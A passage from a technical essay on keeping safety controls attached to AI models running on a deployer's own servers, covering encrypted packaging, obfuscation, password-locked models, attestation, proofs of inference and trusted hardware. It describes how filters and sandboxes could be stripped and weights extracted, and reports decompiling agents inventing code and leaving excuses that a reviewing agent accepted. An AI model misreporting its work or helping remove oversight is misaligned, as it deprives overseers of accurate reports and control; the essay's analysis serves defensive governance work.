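The method may also cope better with labelling mistakes. Once part of the model specialises in a subject, it could in principle absorb related text that nobody had marked, whereas a filter that misses a document lets it through. The research so far is small-scale, and hacking would be a hard test because it draws on ordinary programming, with no obvious way to separate the two.

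O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler way for hosted services to get a similar result. A provider could train the model on filtered data, keep the sensitive material in a separate database, and let the model use that database only for trusted users' requests. The model's ability to use documents it is given is a weakness when the deployer owns everything, but it would be useful here because the provider would control which documents the model receives.

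A deployer with its own copy of the model faces the same problem with a missing module as with missing training data. But the developer still has the module, and if somebody leaked it, every deployer could restore the ability without collecting data or training anything.

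## Constraints compiled or encrypted into the software

A developer could also give the deployer the whole model, but in a form that runs only through the developer's own program. Suppose a vendor sells the small firm a coding assistant for its server, with the weights, the filter and the approval prompt packaged in one program. A compiler has translated the program's readable source code into machine instructions, which are much harder to follow. The vendor ships only those instructions, so the firm can't open a file and delete the line that calls the filter. The vendor may also encrypt the weights, so the file on the disk is useless without the program.

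Everything still runs on the firm's machines, so the protection depends mostly on how much work it takes to separate the model from its check. AI agents have recently made that kind of work much easier.

### Open releases and closed products

Building constraints into the software does not work for an ordinary open-weight model. The developer publishes the weights in a documented format that several free runtimes can load, so a deployer could avoid a runtime with a compulsory filter by choosing another. To keep the check with the model, the developer has to withhold the plain weights, which makes the release a closed product even if the download is free.

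| What the deployer receives | Where the key is | What keeps the deployer from an unchecked model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | There is no key | Nothing |
| Plain weights packed into a compiled program | There is no key | The work of understanding the program |
| Encrypted weights and a program that contains the key | On the deployer's disk, in disguise | The same work, with more steps |
| Encrypted weights and a program that fetches the key at each start | On the vendor's server, then in the deployer's memory | The vendor's consent, then the same work |
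| Encrypted weights and a key inside a protected processor | In hardware that tries to keep it from the machine's owner | The strength of the hardware |

In the fourth arrangement, the vendor has some real power. It can refuse to send the key to a customer that broke the contract, but this doesn't stop a customer that has already copied the decrypted weights from using them.

Closed packaging also has drawbacks for honest customers. The firm could fine-tune the model only if the vendor had built that feature into the product, and outside researchers would lose direct access to the weights.

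### A key's path from disk to processor

An encrypted model goes through four stages on the firm's server:

1. **Storage.** The weights are on the disk in scrambled form. Somebody who stole the disk would get nothing useful, unless the key was on it too.
2. **Start-up.** The program obtains the key, either from its own code or from the vendor.
3. **Loading.** The program decrypts the weights into memory. It has to, because a GPU multiplies ordinary numbers and can't get a sensible answer from scrambled ones.
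4. **Use.** For each token, the processor reads the weights and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text.

From the third stage on, the server holds the weights in usable form. The firm's administrator controls the operating system, and an ordinary operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs. The program can make the weights harder to read by decrypting them in small pieces, or by shutting down if it detects that somebody is watching, but each piece still has to be readable when the processor uses it. The filter's verdict passes through the same memory, so it is no safer than the weights.

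Any machine that computes with a secret must hold that secret in usable form, and whoever controls the machine can in principle extract it. Encryption works well when it protects the firm's disk from a thief, but here the vendor wants it to protect the weights from the firm, whose own server has to decrypt them.

A safety control might survive if it runs on hardware that even the owner can't read, or if it relies on mathematics that lets a machine compute with a secret without decrypting it. Cryptographers have worked on the second approach for decades, with remarkable results, but so far these are of little use for a large model.

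### Protecting a program from its host

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin addressed this problem in a 1998 paper, *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*. Their agents were small programs meant to travel from one computer to another on their owner's behalf, for example to compare air fares. A dishonest airline's computer could read such a program's spending limit or alter the program to prefer that airline. Many people at the time thought only special hardware could prevent this.

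Sander and Tschudin showed that for some functions, mainly polynomials, software alone could hide what a program computed. The owner encrypts a function *f* into another function *f′* and sends it to the host. The host runs *f′* on its own input without learning *f*, and gets an encrypted result that only the owner can decrypt. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009, extends the idea to any computation, but it takes a lot of computing time.

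The answers come out encrypted, so the small firm would have to send each of the coding assistant's replies to the vendor for decryption. The vendor could screen the reply at that point and the firm could not prevent it, so this control would hold. But the firm would depend on the vendor for every answer, much as it would with a hosted model, while also paying for the server. The vendor really wants a program that keeps its inner workings secret and gives its answers in plain text.

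### Why no method turns every program into a black box

An obfuscated program runs normally but hides how it works. Ideally, it would be a black box, so that a user could enter any input but learn nothing except the output. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined this ideal exactly in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* and proved that no general method can achieve it.

Let *O* be an obfuscator, which turns a program *P* into a scrambled program *O(P)* that computes the same function and is not unreasonably larger or slower. The black-box condition says that for every efficient attacker *A* there is an efficient simulator *S* such that, for every *P*,

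the gap between Pr[*A*(*O(P)*) = 1] and Pr[*S* with black-box access to *P* = 1] is negligible.

The attacker sees the scrambled code, while the simulator can only run *P* on inputs of its choice and knows how long *P* is. If the gap between their chances of answering "1" is always negligible, the attacker learns nothing from the code that it could not have learned from the program's answers. A gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the program's length.

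The proof builds programs that break this condition however well anyone scrambles them. A simplified version uses two programs and two long random secrets, *a* and *b*:

- The first program outputs *b* if its input is *a*. For any other input it outputs 0.
- The second program takes another program as its input and runs it on *a*. It outputs 1 if the result is *b*, and otherwise 0.

Somebody who holds the code of both programs can feed the first to the second and get 1. If they fed it a dummy that always outputs 0 instead, they would get 0. So anybody with the code can tell the real program from the dummy. Scrambling the first program doesn't prevent this, because it still outputs *b* when the second program runs it on *a*.

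Somebody with only black-box access can't tell them apart. The first program will output 0 for every input they try, since they have almost no chance of guessing *a*. They also have no code to feed to the second program and don't know enough to write it. Somebody with the code can therefore learn a fact that black-box access doesn't provide. Combining the two programs gives one that nobody can turn into a black box.

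Barak and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. It proves that no obfuscation method works for every program, so a vendor can't rely on one, but it doesn't prove that a coding assistant is impossible to obfuscate. Two extensions of the result make the situation look worse for models. Under standard assumptions, the impossibility still holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. These circuits are rather like simple neural networks, with units that add up their inputs and switch on above a certain total, so limiting the method to programs of that general shape doesn't avoid the problem. There are also encryption schemes, secure in the usual sense, whose key anyone can recover from any program that encrypts with it, so a strong cipher isn't enough to show that a key hidden inside a program is safe.

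A perfect black box would stop the firm from removing the filter, but the filter would miss just as many harmful requests as before. A user could still look for wording that gets past it, or collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers responded with a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. It doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden.

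This guarantee is more useful than it sounds. Suppose the vendor's product includes a model that contains instructions for making a nerve agent, along with a filter that blocks every answer revealing them. Suppose also that a second program of the same size could give identical answers to all prompts without containing the instructions. Once both programs are scrambled, an attacker can't tell them apart. The attacker therefore can't extract the instructions from the first, because the same attack would have to work on the second, which doesn't contain them. The argument requires only that the second program could exist, so the vendor wouldn't need to build it.

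In effect, scrambling would make a filtered product as safe as one whose developer had left the knowledge out of the training data. But this guarantee requires the two programs to give the same output for every input. If the filter lets even one dangerous answer through, a program without the knowledge can't match it, and the guarantee no longer covers that answer.

For years nobody knew whether such obfuscators existed, because researchers kept breaking the assumptions behind the proposed ones. In 2020, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, gave a construction that is secure if a few well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The construction is a major theoretical result, but the paper does not present it as software for practical use.

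A rough calculation suggests that obfuscating a language model is far from practical. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Obfuscators work on logic gates, the elementary yes-or-no operations inside a chip. At about a thousand gates for each arithmetic step, the model needs some 16 trillion gates per token. The known constructions wrap layers of encryption around such a circuit, which turns each simple step into a very large number of complicated ones. Early implementations of other constructions managed only tiny functions, such as checking a short password. The leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the one in this example.

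### Programs that run only once

A vendor might settle for limiting how often the firm can use a program. Software can't do this alone, because the firm can copy the program before running it and start again from the copy. *One-Time Programs* (Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, 2008) proposes solving this by adding a very simple piece of hardware.

The hardware is a small memory that holds two keys. The user can read either one, and the memory then destroys the other. The vendor supplies one such memory for each bit of the input, along with an encrypted version of the program. To run the program, the user reads the key from each memory that matches its bit of the input, 0 or 1. Those keys unlock the program's answer for that input and no other. Running the program on a different input would require at least one key that has been destroyed. The vendor can allow a hundred runs by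 supplying a hundred sets of memories, each with its own encrypted program.

This escapes the 2001 impossibility result because the user never holds a program that they can feed to another program or run repeatedly. The overhead is again enormous for a language model. With common techniques, the encrypted program takes roughly 32 bytes per gate, so the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 500 terabytes of new material for every token. The design also relies on the firm being unable to open the memories and read both keys, which still means trusting hardware, though much less of it than a whole protected processor.

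### What happened to models in phone apps

Commercial vendors mostly rely on ordinary encryption and on making the program hard to read, with no proof that either is secure. Phone apps were an early test of these methods, because many include small models for tasks such as recognising a face or reading a bank card.

In the best-known count, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of those, 41% had no protection for their models. The researchers extracted the model from 66% of the protected apps they tried, using methods they describe as unsophisticated. If that rate held for every protected app, models could be extracted from about four fifths of the 1,468.

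The study is old, and some developers have surely improved their protection since. It also covered small, cheap models, which nobody would have put much effort into protecting. A vendor would try harder to protect a valuable language model, but people who wanted it would also try harder to get it. The researchers succeeded before AI agents could help them.

### Models that need a key to work well

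Some researchers have tried building the key into the model's behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They wanted to find out whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities, and found that they mostly could. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples often fully restored an ability. It sometimes restored other abilities too, including some locked behind a different password.

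A lock of this kind is a trained behavior, much like a refusal, and the model's abilities are still in the unencrypted weights. There is little reason to expect the lock to last longer than a refusal.

Tse and colleagues describe a different proposal, parameter-level encryption, which would prevent anyone from running or modifying the model until its weights had been decrypted with authorisation. They pair it with GPU-managed keys and cite, among other sources, a 2024 OpenAI post about securing the hardware that runs advanced AI. They call the approach conceptually promising but say that nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier-scale model.

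The protection depends more on what the encryption is paired with than on the encryption itself. If ordinary software performs the authorised step, the decrypted weights end up in memory that the firm controls, as in the third stage of the key's path. If the GPU performs it and keeps the result hidden from the rest of the machine, the protection is only as strong as the GPU's own security. Parameter-level encryption therefore still needs protected hardware, although it could control who may use the model on that hardware.

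### AI agents and the cost of reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without its source code. It used to take enough skilled labour to protect programs fairly well. For example, volunteers have long tried to rebuild the source code of old video games, a task called decompilation. The administrator of decomp.dev, a website for these projects, told users that even a moderately sized game had historically taken several active contributors years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that on October 15, 2026 the administrator announced the site would close. AI had made the work so fast that it was no longer possible to tell which projects people were leading.

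The same announcement says that many of the quick results barely work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* also cautions that AI doesn't deserve all the credit, since many of the games that reached milestones that autumn had five or six years of volunteer work behind them. It also attributes the speed to better tools and an automatic test. In these projects the new source code has to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original game, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person checking its work.

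One programmer's experience shows how much that test matters. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild a popular shooting game over three months. In the first month, four agents decompiled about 80% of it. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, but much of the code was wrong because the agents had invented some logic and left other parts out. The agent that reviewed their work accepted the excuses they wrote in their comments. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic check of whether each function matched the original. By the time Tom's Hardware covered the project in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions matched byte for byte.

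Games seldom have strong protection against this, so they are weak evidence of what a vendor that tries hard can achieve. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested that case. They wrote 19 new programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen the code in training. They also built 44 protective measures, more than half of which have no public version as far as they know. Some decrypt the program a little at a time, some react to being watched, and some fetch a fresh key from a licence server for each run. Each test had six tasks, and a model scored one point for each it completed.

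| Model | Effect of protection on its score out of 6 | Cost per point, compared with unprotected programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Fell by 0.10 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fell from 4.69 to 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fell from 5.33 to 0.32 | 9 times or more |
| The five other models | Fell to 0.33 or less | 9 to 35 times |

Protection worked very well against most of these models. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unprotected programs but failed almost completely on the protected ones. But for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, 44 professional-grade measures only raised the cost by half. It averaged $13.50 and 18 minutes per program across all the programs.

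Those averages leave out many attempts. GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions of the programs, largely because OpenAI's safeguards made it refuse the rest. When the companies ran their models internally without those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the versions on a single attempt, and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. An outsider with four answers would still have to work out which was right. So compiled products are currently protected in part by safeguards that may block people from using the best model for reverse engineering.

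A deployer can avoid that refusal by using an open-weight model, but these have so far been much weaker at this work. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash averaged 0.85 out of 6 across protected and unprotected programs, and GLM-5.2 averaged 0.21. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) found a more capable one in Kimi K3, which understood the code of two small programs about as well as the best human analysts, as did two hosted models. Large programs are harder because agents tend to read as much code as they can at once. Among 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, were too big for a model that can take in a million tokens. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by 3 to 12 months, one as good as GPT-6 Astra at this work should be available to download during 2027.

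### How much delay is left

None of these tests involved a packaged language model, and there are reasons to think one would be easier to open than a game. An attacker wouldn't need to rebuild the vendor's source code, because nearly all of the value is in the weights, which remain very large tables of numbers after the program is compiled. The attacker could also check the result automatically, because a correctly recovered model should give the same answers as the product. But the vendor of a valuable model could use stronger protection than a game studio does, and could change it with every update.

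A vendor should probably expect these constraints to delay a capable attacker by days or weeks if the attacker has an unrestricted frontier model, and perhaps by months if the attacker has only open-weight models. This is a guess from related evidence, and the second figure will shrink. As with altered weights, one success is enough if the attacker shares the result.

A short delay may still be useful, because monthly updates could keep casual users from ever finding an unprotected copy of the current version. Bypassing the protection is also a deliberate act, whereas fine-tuning can erode a refusal by accident. A person identified as having bypassed the protection can face consequences. Heumann took down two earlier posts about the game and writes that "corporate America was here to ruin our fun".

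The small firm has less reason than most to attack its coding assistant. If the filter became a nuisance, downloading an open-weight model would be easier than breaking the package's protection and would not breach the firm's contract with the vendor. Attacking the package would be worthwhile only if its model were clearly better than any the firm could download. Developers with the most capable closed models therefore risk the most by shipping them under software protection alone, and have the strongest reason to keep them on their own servers or insist on protected hardware.

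## Attestation: proof to an outside party of what is running

A customer normally has to take the small firm's word that its agent runs in a sandbox. Remote attestation provides better evidence because the machine's hardware signs a statement of which software is running. The owner can change the software but shouldn't be able to forge the signature, so an outsider can check the statement without visiting the server or trusting its administrator.

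Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the usual vocabulary. The document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is informational and does not prescribe a message format. It names these roles, among others:

| Role | In the small firm's case |
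|---|---|
| Attester | The firm's server |
| Endorser | The chip manufacturer, which vouches for the server's signing key |
| Reference value provider | Whoever publishes the hashes of approved software |
| Verifier | A service that checks the server's statement |
| Relying party | The customer, which decides what to grant |

### From start-up to decision

One round of attestation has five steps:

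1. When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing one byte of the file gives a completely different number. Read-only code hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system, and the chain can continue up to the runtime and the wrapper.
2. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
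3. The hardware signs the hashes and the nonce with a secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. The relying party reads the verifier's result and grants or refuses what the firm wants.

The signature is useful evidence only if the key belongs to a genuine chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes Nvidia's method for its GPUs. Each chip has a unique secret fused into it at manufacture. The chip combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, and a chain of five certificates connects the key to Nvidia.

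Attestation of an AI server has to cover its main processor, its GPUs and the weights. The service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) does this with one measured software image. The image includes a program that checks the GPU, and the runtime starts only if the GPU passes. The weights are downloaded separately, so the image also contains the hashes of the approved weight files, and a loader checks the downloaded files against these hashes before loading them. A customer who approves the image's hash therefore also approves the weights.

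### The signed statement

The statement can be written as

*σ* = Sign(*sk*; *m*, *n*, *d*)

Here *m* is the measurement, meaning the hash or hashes of the software, and *n* is the nonce. *d* is optional extra data. An AI service can set *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is a request and *r* is the reply, which ties the statement to one particular answer. *sk* is the chip's secret key and *σ* is the resulting signature. The server sends *m*, *n*, *d* and *σ*, along with the certificates for *pk*, the public key that matches *sk*. The verifier accepts the statement if all of these hold:

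- Verify(*pk*; *σ*, *m*, *n*, *d*) = 1, which means that the signature fits the data
- the certificates link *pk* to a manufacturer the verifier trusts
- *n* is the number the verifier has just sent
- *m* ∈ *A*, where *A* is the approved list

Without *n*, the firm could save a statement, change its software, and then send the old statement again. But *n* only shows when the statement was signed. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may sign values it collected at start-up, and that its state may change immediately after it signs. A customer can partly address this by requesting statements often.

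Attestation depends on *sk* staying secret from the server's owner. This is a strong assumption when the owner has the chip in its own building and can physically attack it.

### Attestation reports but does not compel

None of these steps stops the firm from running whatever it likes. If the administrator deletes the sandbox, the hardware measures the altered wrapper and signs an accurate statement about it. Deleting the sandbox hurts the firm only if a relying party then withholds something the firm wants.

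Birkholz and colleagues describe several uses of attestation. In one, a healthcare system refuses to send records to a machine in an unknown state. In another, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. This could restrict an encrypted model to approved software, but it can't work for an open-weight model because the deployer already has the weights.

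How much attestation constrains the firm also depends on whether the firm can collect the reward while also running a second, unattested copy of the agent. Software is easy to copy, and an attestation of one machine provides no evidence about what another is running.

| Relying party | What it can withhold | Can a second copy benefit from it? | The firm's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | The key to the weights | No, while the key stays inside protected hardware | An open-weight model |
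| Customer | Its data | No, while the data stays inside the approved software | Other customers |
| Network operator or code host | A connection | Only by passing its work through the approved copy | Another provider |
| Insurer | Cover for the whole firm | Yes | Another insurer, or none |

Attestation therefore works best when the approved copy itself uses the reward. An insurer that lowers a firm's premium after checking one server still doesn't know what the firm runs on its other machines. The insurer would also need an inventory of the firm's machines, or a contract that penalizes the firm for hiding a machine.

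A relying party can avoid the second-copy problem by asking for evidence about the work instead of the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to put new code into production. A central service refuses until it receives signed statements from an automated test system, a code-review system and a security scanner. Each statement names the request and expires after a set time. The signatures come from these services, not the agent's hardware, so it doesn't matter which copy of the agent wrote the code.

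### The firm with a customer who asks

Suppose a hospital hires the firm to maintain its appointment software. The hospital will share its code and test data only with an agent that has a sandbox, a filter and an approval prompt. The firm buys a server that supports attestation, and the two sides agree on an open-source wrapper. The hospital adds the hash of the finished image to its approved list.

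Every hour, the hospital's verifier sends a nonce and checks the reply. If the server passes, the hospital sends a key that opens the data for another hour. The key is encrypted so that only the measured software can read it. If somebody at the firm removes the approval prompt so that the agent can work overnight, the software's hash changes and the next check fails. The agent loses access to the hospital's data within the hour, and only the hospital can restore it.

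Attestation constrains the firm even though it owns the model, the runtime and the wrapper. The administrator could still decide that working overnight is worth more than the contract. The proof also shows only that the wrapper asks for approval, and no signature can stop a tired programmer from approving every request without reading it.

### The firm with nobody asking

Suppose instead that the firm's customers care only about the finished code. The same server can still sign statements, but nobody receives them. If the administrator removes the prompt, the hash changes, but no customer sees the change and the firm loses nothing. A firm that expects nobody to ask for attestation has no reason to buy hardware that supports it, and a determined misuser has good reason to avoid such hardware.

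Checks inside the agent program don't fill this gap. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a group of organisations that refuse to run an agent unless its model, tools and system prompt hash match approved versions. The comparison runs in the same process as the agent and uses no signed reports. The paper explains that a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. The administrator of the firm's server could delete the comparison.

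Signed records kept for later inspection help only if an outsider already has a copy. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) concedes that an operator with access to both a log and its signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again. A customer who had saved an earlier version could prove the change but not prevent it.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the server loaded an approved program, but not that the program is safe. If an approved wrapper has a flaw, every server that runs it has the same flaw and still passes the check.

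Some researchers want the hardware to sign statements about behaviour as well. *KNOX* (2026) produces a signed statement for each step of an agent's run, including every model call and every decision to allow or stop an action. It also ties the agent's permissions to the original request, so nobody can later substitute broader ones. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a customer wants to know, but someone still has to write limits that separate harmful actions from ordinary ones.

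Attestation also covers only the measured software. The term *d* lets the hospital detect whether the firm altered a reply on the way. But once the firm has the reply in readable form, the firm can edit it, combine it with other material or run it on a different machine. An ordinary attestation statement also doesn't show where the server is, because proving a chip's location requires a separate method.

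### Keeping the approved list

The approved list may be the hardest part of the system to maintain. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence depends on an up-to-date list, as well as on the protected hardware and trust in the manufacturer. Legitimate servers fail the check after a security update if the list doesn't yet include the new version. If nobody removes old entries, a server with a known flaw still passes.

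Suppose the hospital accepts five versions each of the GPU driver, the runtime, the wrapper and the weights. If one hash covers all four parts, the hospital needs a list of 5⁴ = 625 accepted hashes. If each part is hashed separately, it needs only 20, as long as every combination is acceptable. RFC 9334 allows separate hashes because a statement can carry many claims.

Customised weights are a harder problem because, after the firm fine-tunes the model on its own code, the new weights have a hash that nobody else has seen. The hospital could approve any weights and rely on the wrapper, but fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, so the hospital might want evidence about the new weights too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running an agreed set of safety tests on protected hardware, which then signs a statement linking the hash of the weights, the tests and the score. Later statements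 link that score to individual prompts and replies. The firm doesn't have to reveal its weights, but the hospital needs a list of acceptable tests and a minimum score, and a good score is evidence only about the questions in those tests.

### Attested inference in current services

The computing overhead is now low. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that Nvidia's protected mode adds less than 7% overhead when running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none with 70 billion. Most of this overhead comes from encrypting data passing between the processor and the GPU.

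Several smaller companies already sell attested inference, according to the survey, and Microsoft's Azure offers a preview. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's and Amazon's model services did not offer it, although both companies' clouds have some of the necessary hardware. It also found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. The paper rates the technique "near-term" and argues that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years.

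Most of these services are meant to protect customers from the company that runs the machines, usually a large cloud provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. When the small firm attests its own server, the firm is the party under suspicion, and it has physical access to the server on its own premises. The overheads should still be low, but an outside party can't have the same confidence in the signature.

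### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to prove something about a wrapper. It considers a developer who offers an agent as an online service and claims to use a particular safety filter. The developer puts the open-source filter in a small program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. Protected hardware measures that program, and the private agent is loaded afterwards as a secret input. Each reply comes with a statement containing the filter program's measurement *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), so users can verify the filter without seeing the developer's prompts.

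The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's protected cloud machines. They altered the filter's code ten times and the signed statement and the reply a hundred times each, and verification caught every change.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Added time for filtering and for writing replies | 25% to 38% |
| Time to produce a signed statement | About 98 milliseconds |
| Time for a user to check it | About 5 milliseconds |
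| Hourly cost of the machine | $0.192, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one |

The price is 18.5 times higher, but still only about $138 a month. Neither figure includes the cost of running a language model, because the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The main filter, Llama Guard 3, also ran on an outside service. The attestation therefore covers the code that sent text to the filter and acted on the verdict, but users have to trust the service that produced it.

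Jin and colleagues stress that this does not prove safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe text, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and find wording that gets past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the filter, so the team suggests limiting the private agent to prompts that cannot execute.

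A user who doubts a final reply could run the same open-source filter on it themselves. Attestation is more useful for steps the user never sees, such as an agent's tool calls. The hospital would care about these calls because a command that copies its data elsewhere may leave no trace in the final answer.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can replace the trusted chip for part of attestation. The deployer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. For each reply, it computes a proof that those weights produce that reply from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without a GPU. The deployer can't forge a proof by opening up its own hardware, because the proof doesn't depend on a secret inside a chip.

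Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that also keeps the weights secret. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one GPU proved about 110 tokens a second and that committing to the weights took 39 minutes. The only earlier proof for this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security but does not promise that the running code matches them exactly.

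*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for open-weight models. It took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only the most likely next token, whereas a Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the point where it stops. But Sable does not hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them. That is harmless for a public model, but the firm might object to revealing the weights of a model it had trained on private code.

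Both systems need exact arithmetic. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so the deployer has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Converting two newer models lowered their scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on a general-knowledge exam and a set of maths problems.

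| Method | Model tested | Added work for the deployer | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 400 billion parameters | About 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable (Solberg) | 30 to 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Protected GPU (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 8 and 70 billion | Under 7%, and almost none | Not reported |

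Checks that take less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal only a sampled path through it. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports about 1% added time on a 13-billion-parameter model. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in tests that changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Solberg describes that check as approximate and statistical. Whoever does it also needs a copy of the model, which is easy to get for an open-weight model.

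Proving every reply would be expensive for the small firm. If its agent processed ten million tokens a day, proving each day's tokens at Sable's rate would take about 63 GPU-hours and cost around $156. The hospital could instead check a random sample, chosen after the firm has handed over all the replies. If the firm had used a different model for 5% of them, the hospital would catch at least one with 60 checks with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

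Even a perfect proof covers only the model's arithmetic. It can show that the approved weights proposed a command, but not that a person approved the command or that a sandbox contained it. To verify those parts of the wrapper, the hospital would still need a signed statement from hardware in the firm's own building.

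## Trusted execution on hardware the deployer holds

The hardware that signs attestation statements can also provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside it. With a TEE, a developer could put usable weights on a customer's server without letting the customer's administrator read them, which ordinary software protection can't do.

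If trusted execution environments (TEEs) worked perfectly, a developer could sell the small firm a closed model that ran only with its filter attached. TEEs work well against an administrator who has only software access, but much less well against someone who can open the server, which the firm can do because the server is in its own office.

### How the processor keeps the operator out

Intel (2026) describes two forms of trusted execution. With SGX, a program puts selected code and data into a protected area called an enclave. With TDX, the protected area is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a physical one. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that applications run normally in a virtual machine protected this way, called a confidential virtual machine, while the hardware enforces the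 protection. This makes confidential virtual machines convenient for AI.

A server's main memory is on separate chips from its processor. Intel's processors encrypt data before sending it to those chips and decrypt it when it returns, so the data is readable only inside the processor. The hardware derives its main key, which no software can read, from a secret fused into the processor and a value that can change at each restart.

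Encryption alone would not stop the processor from decrypting data for any program that requested it, so Intel's processors reserve certain keys for confidential virtual machines and track which blocks of memory belong to them. If the administrator's software tries to read one of those blocks, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the contents. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an IBM analysis, reports that TDX also encrypts the processor's own working state. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, notes that a TEE also turns off debugging features, which would let an outsider watch or alter the program.

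The remaining step uses attestation to tie secrets to particular software. An outside key server sends a decryption key only if the signed attestation shows that the machine has loaded an approved program.

### Protected GPUs and what they cost in speed

A protected CPU is little use for a language model if the weights go to an unprotected GPU. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, calls Nvidia's H100 the first GPU to support confidential computing. The H100's protected mode covers the whole chip, including its memory. The CPU also needs a trusted execution environment, because it starts the GPU's work and handles the prompts and weights in readable form. Usually, a confidential virtual machine decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the GPU and sends it.

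Several groups have measured how much this slows a model down:

- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an H100 produced 4% to 8% less output, with a smaller loss for larger batches and longer inputs. A batch is the set of requests that a GPU handles together.
- *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for the newer H200. The overhead is high for small batches and short inputs, because each transfer needs extra copying between protected and unprotected memory.
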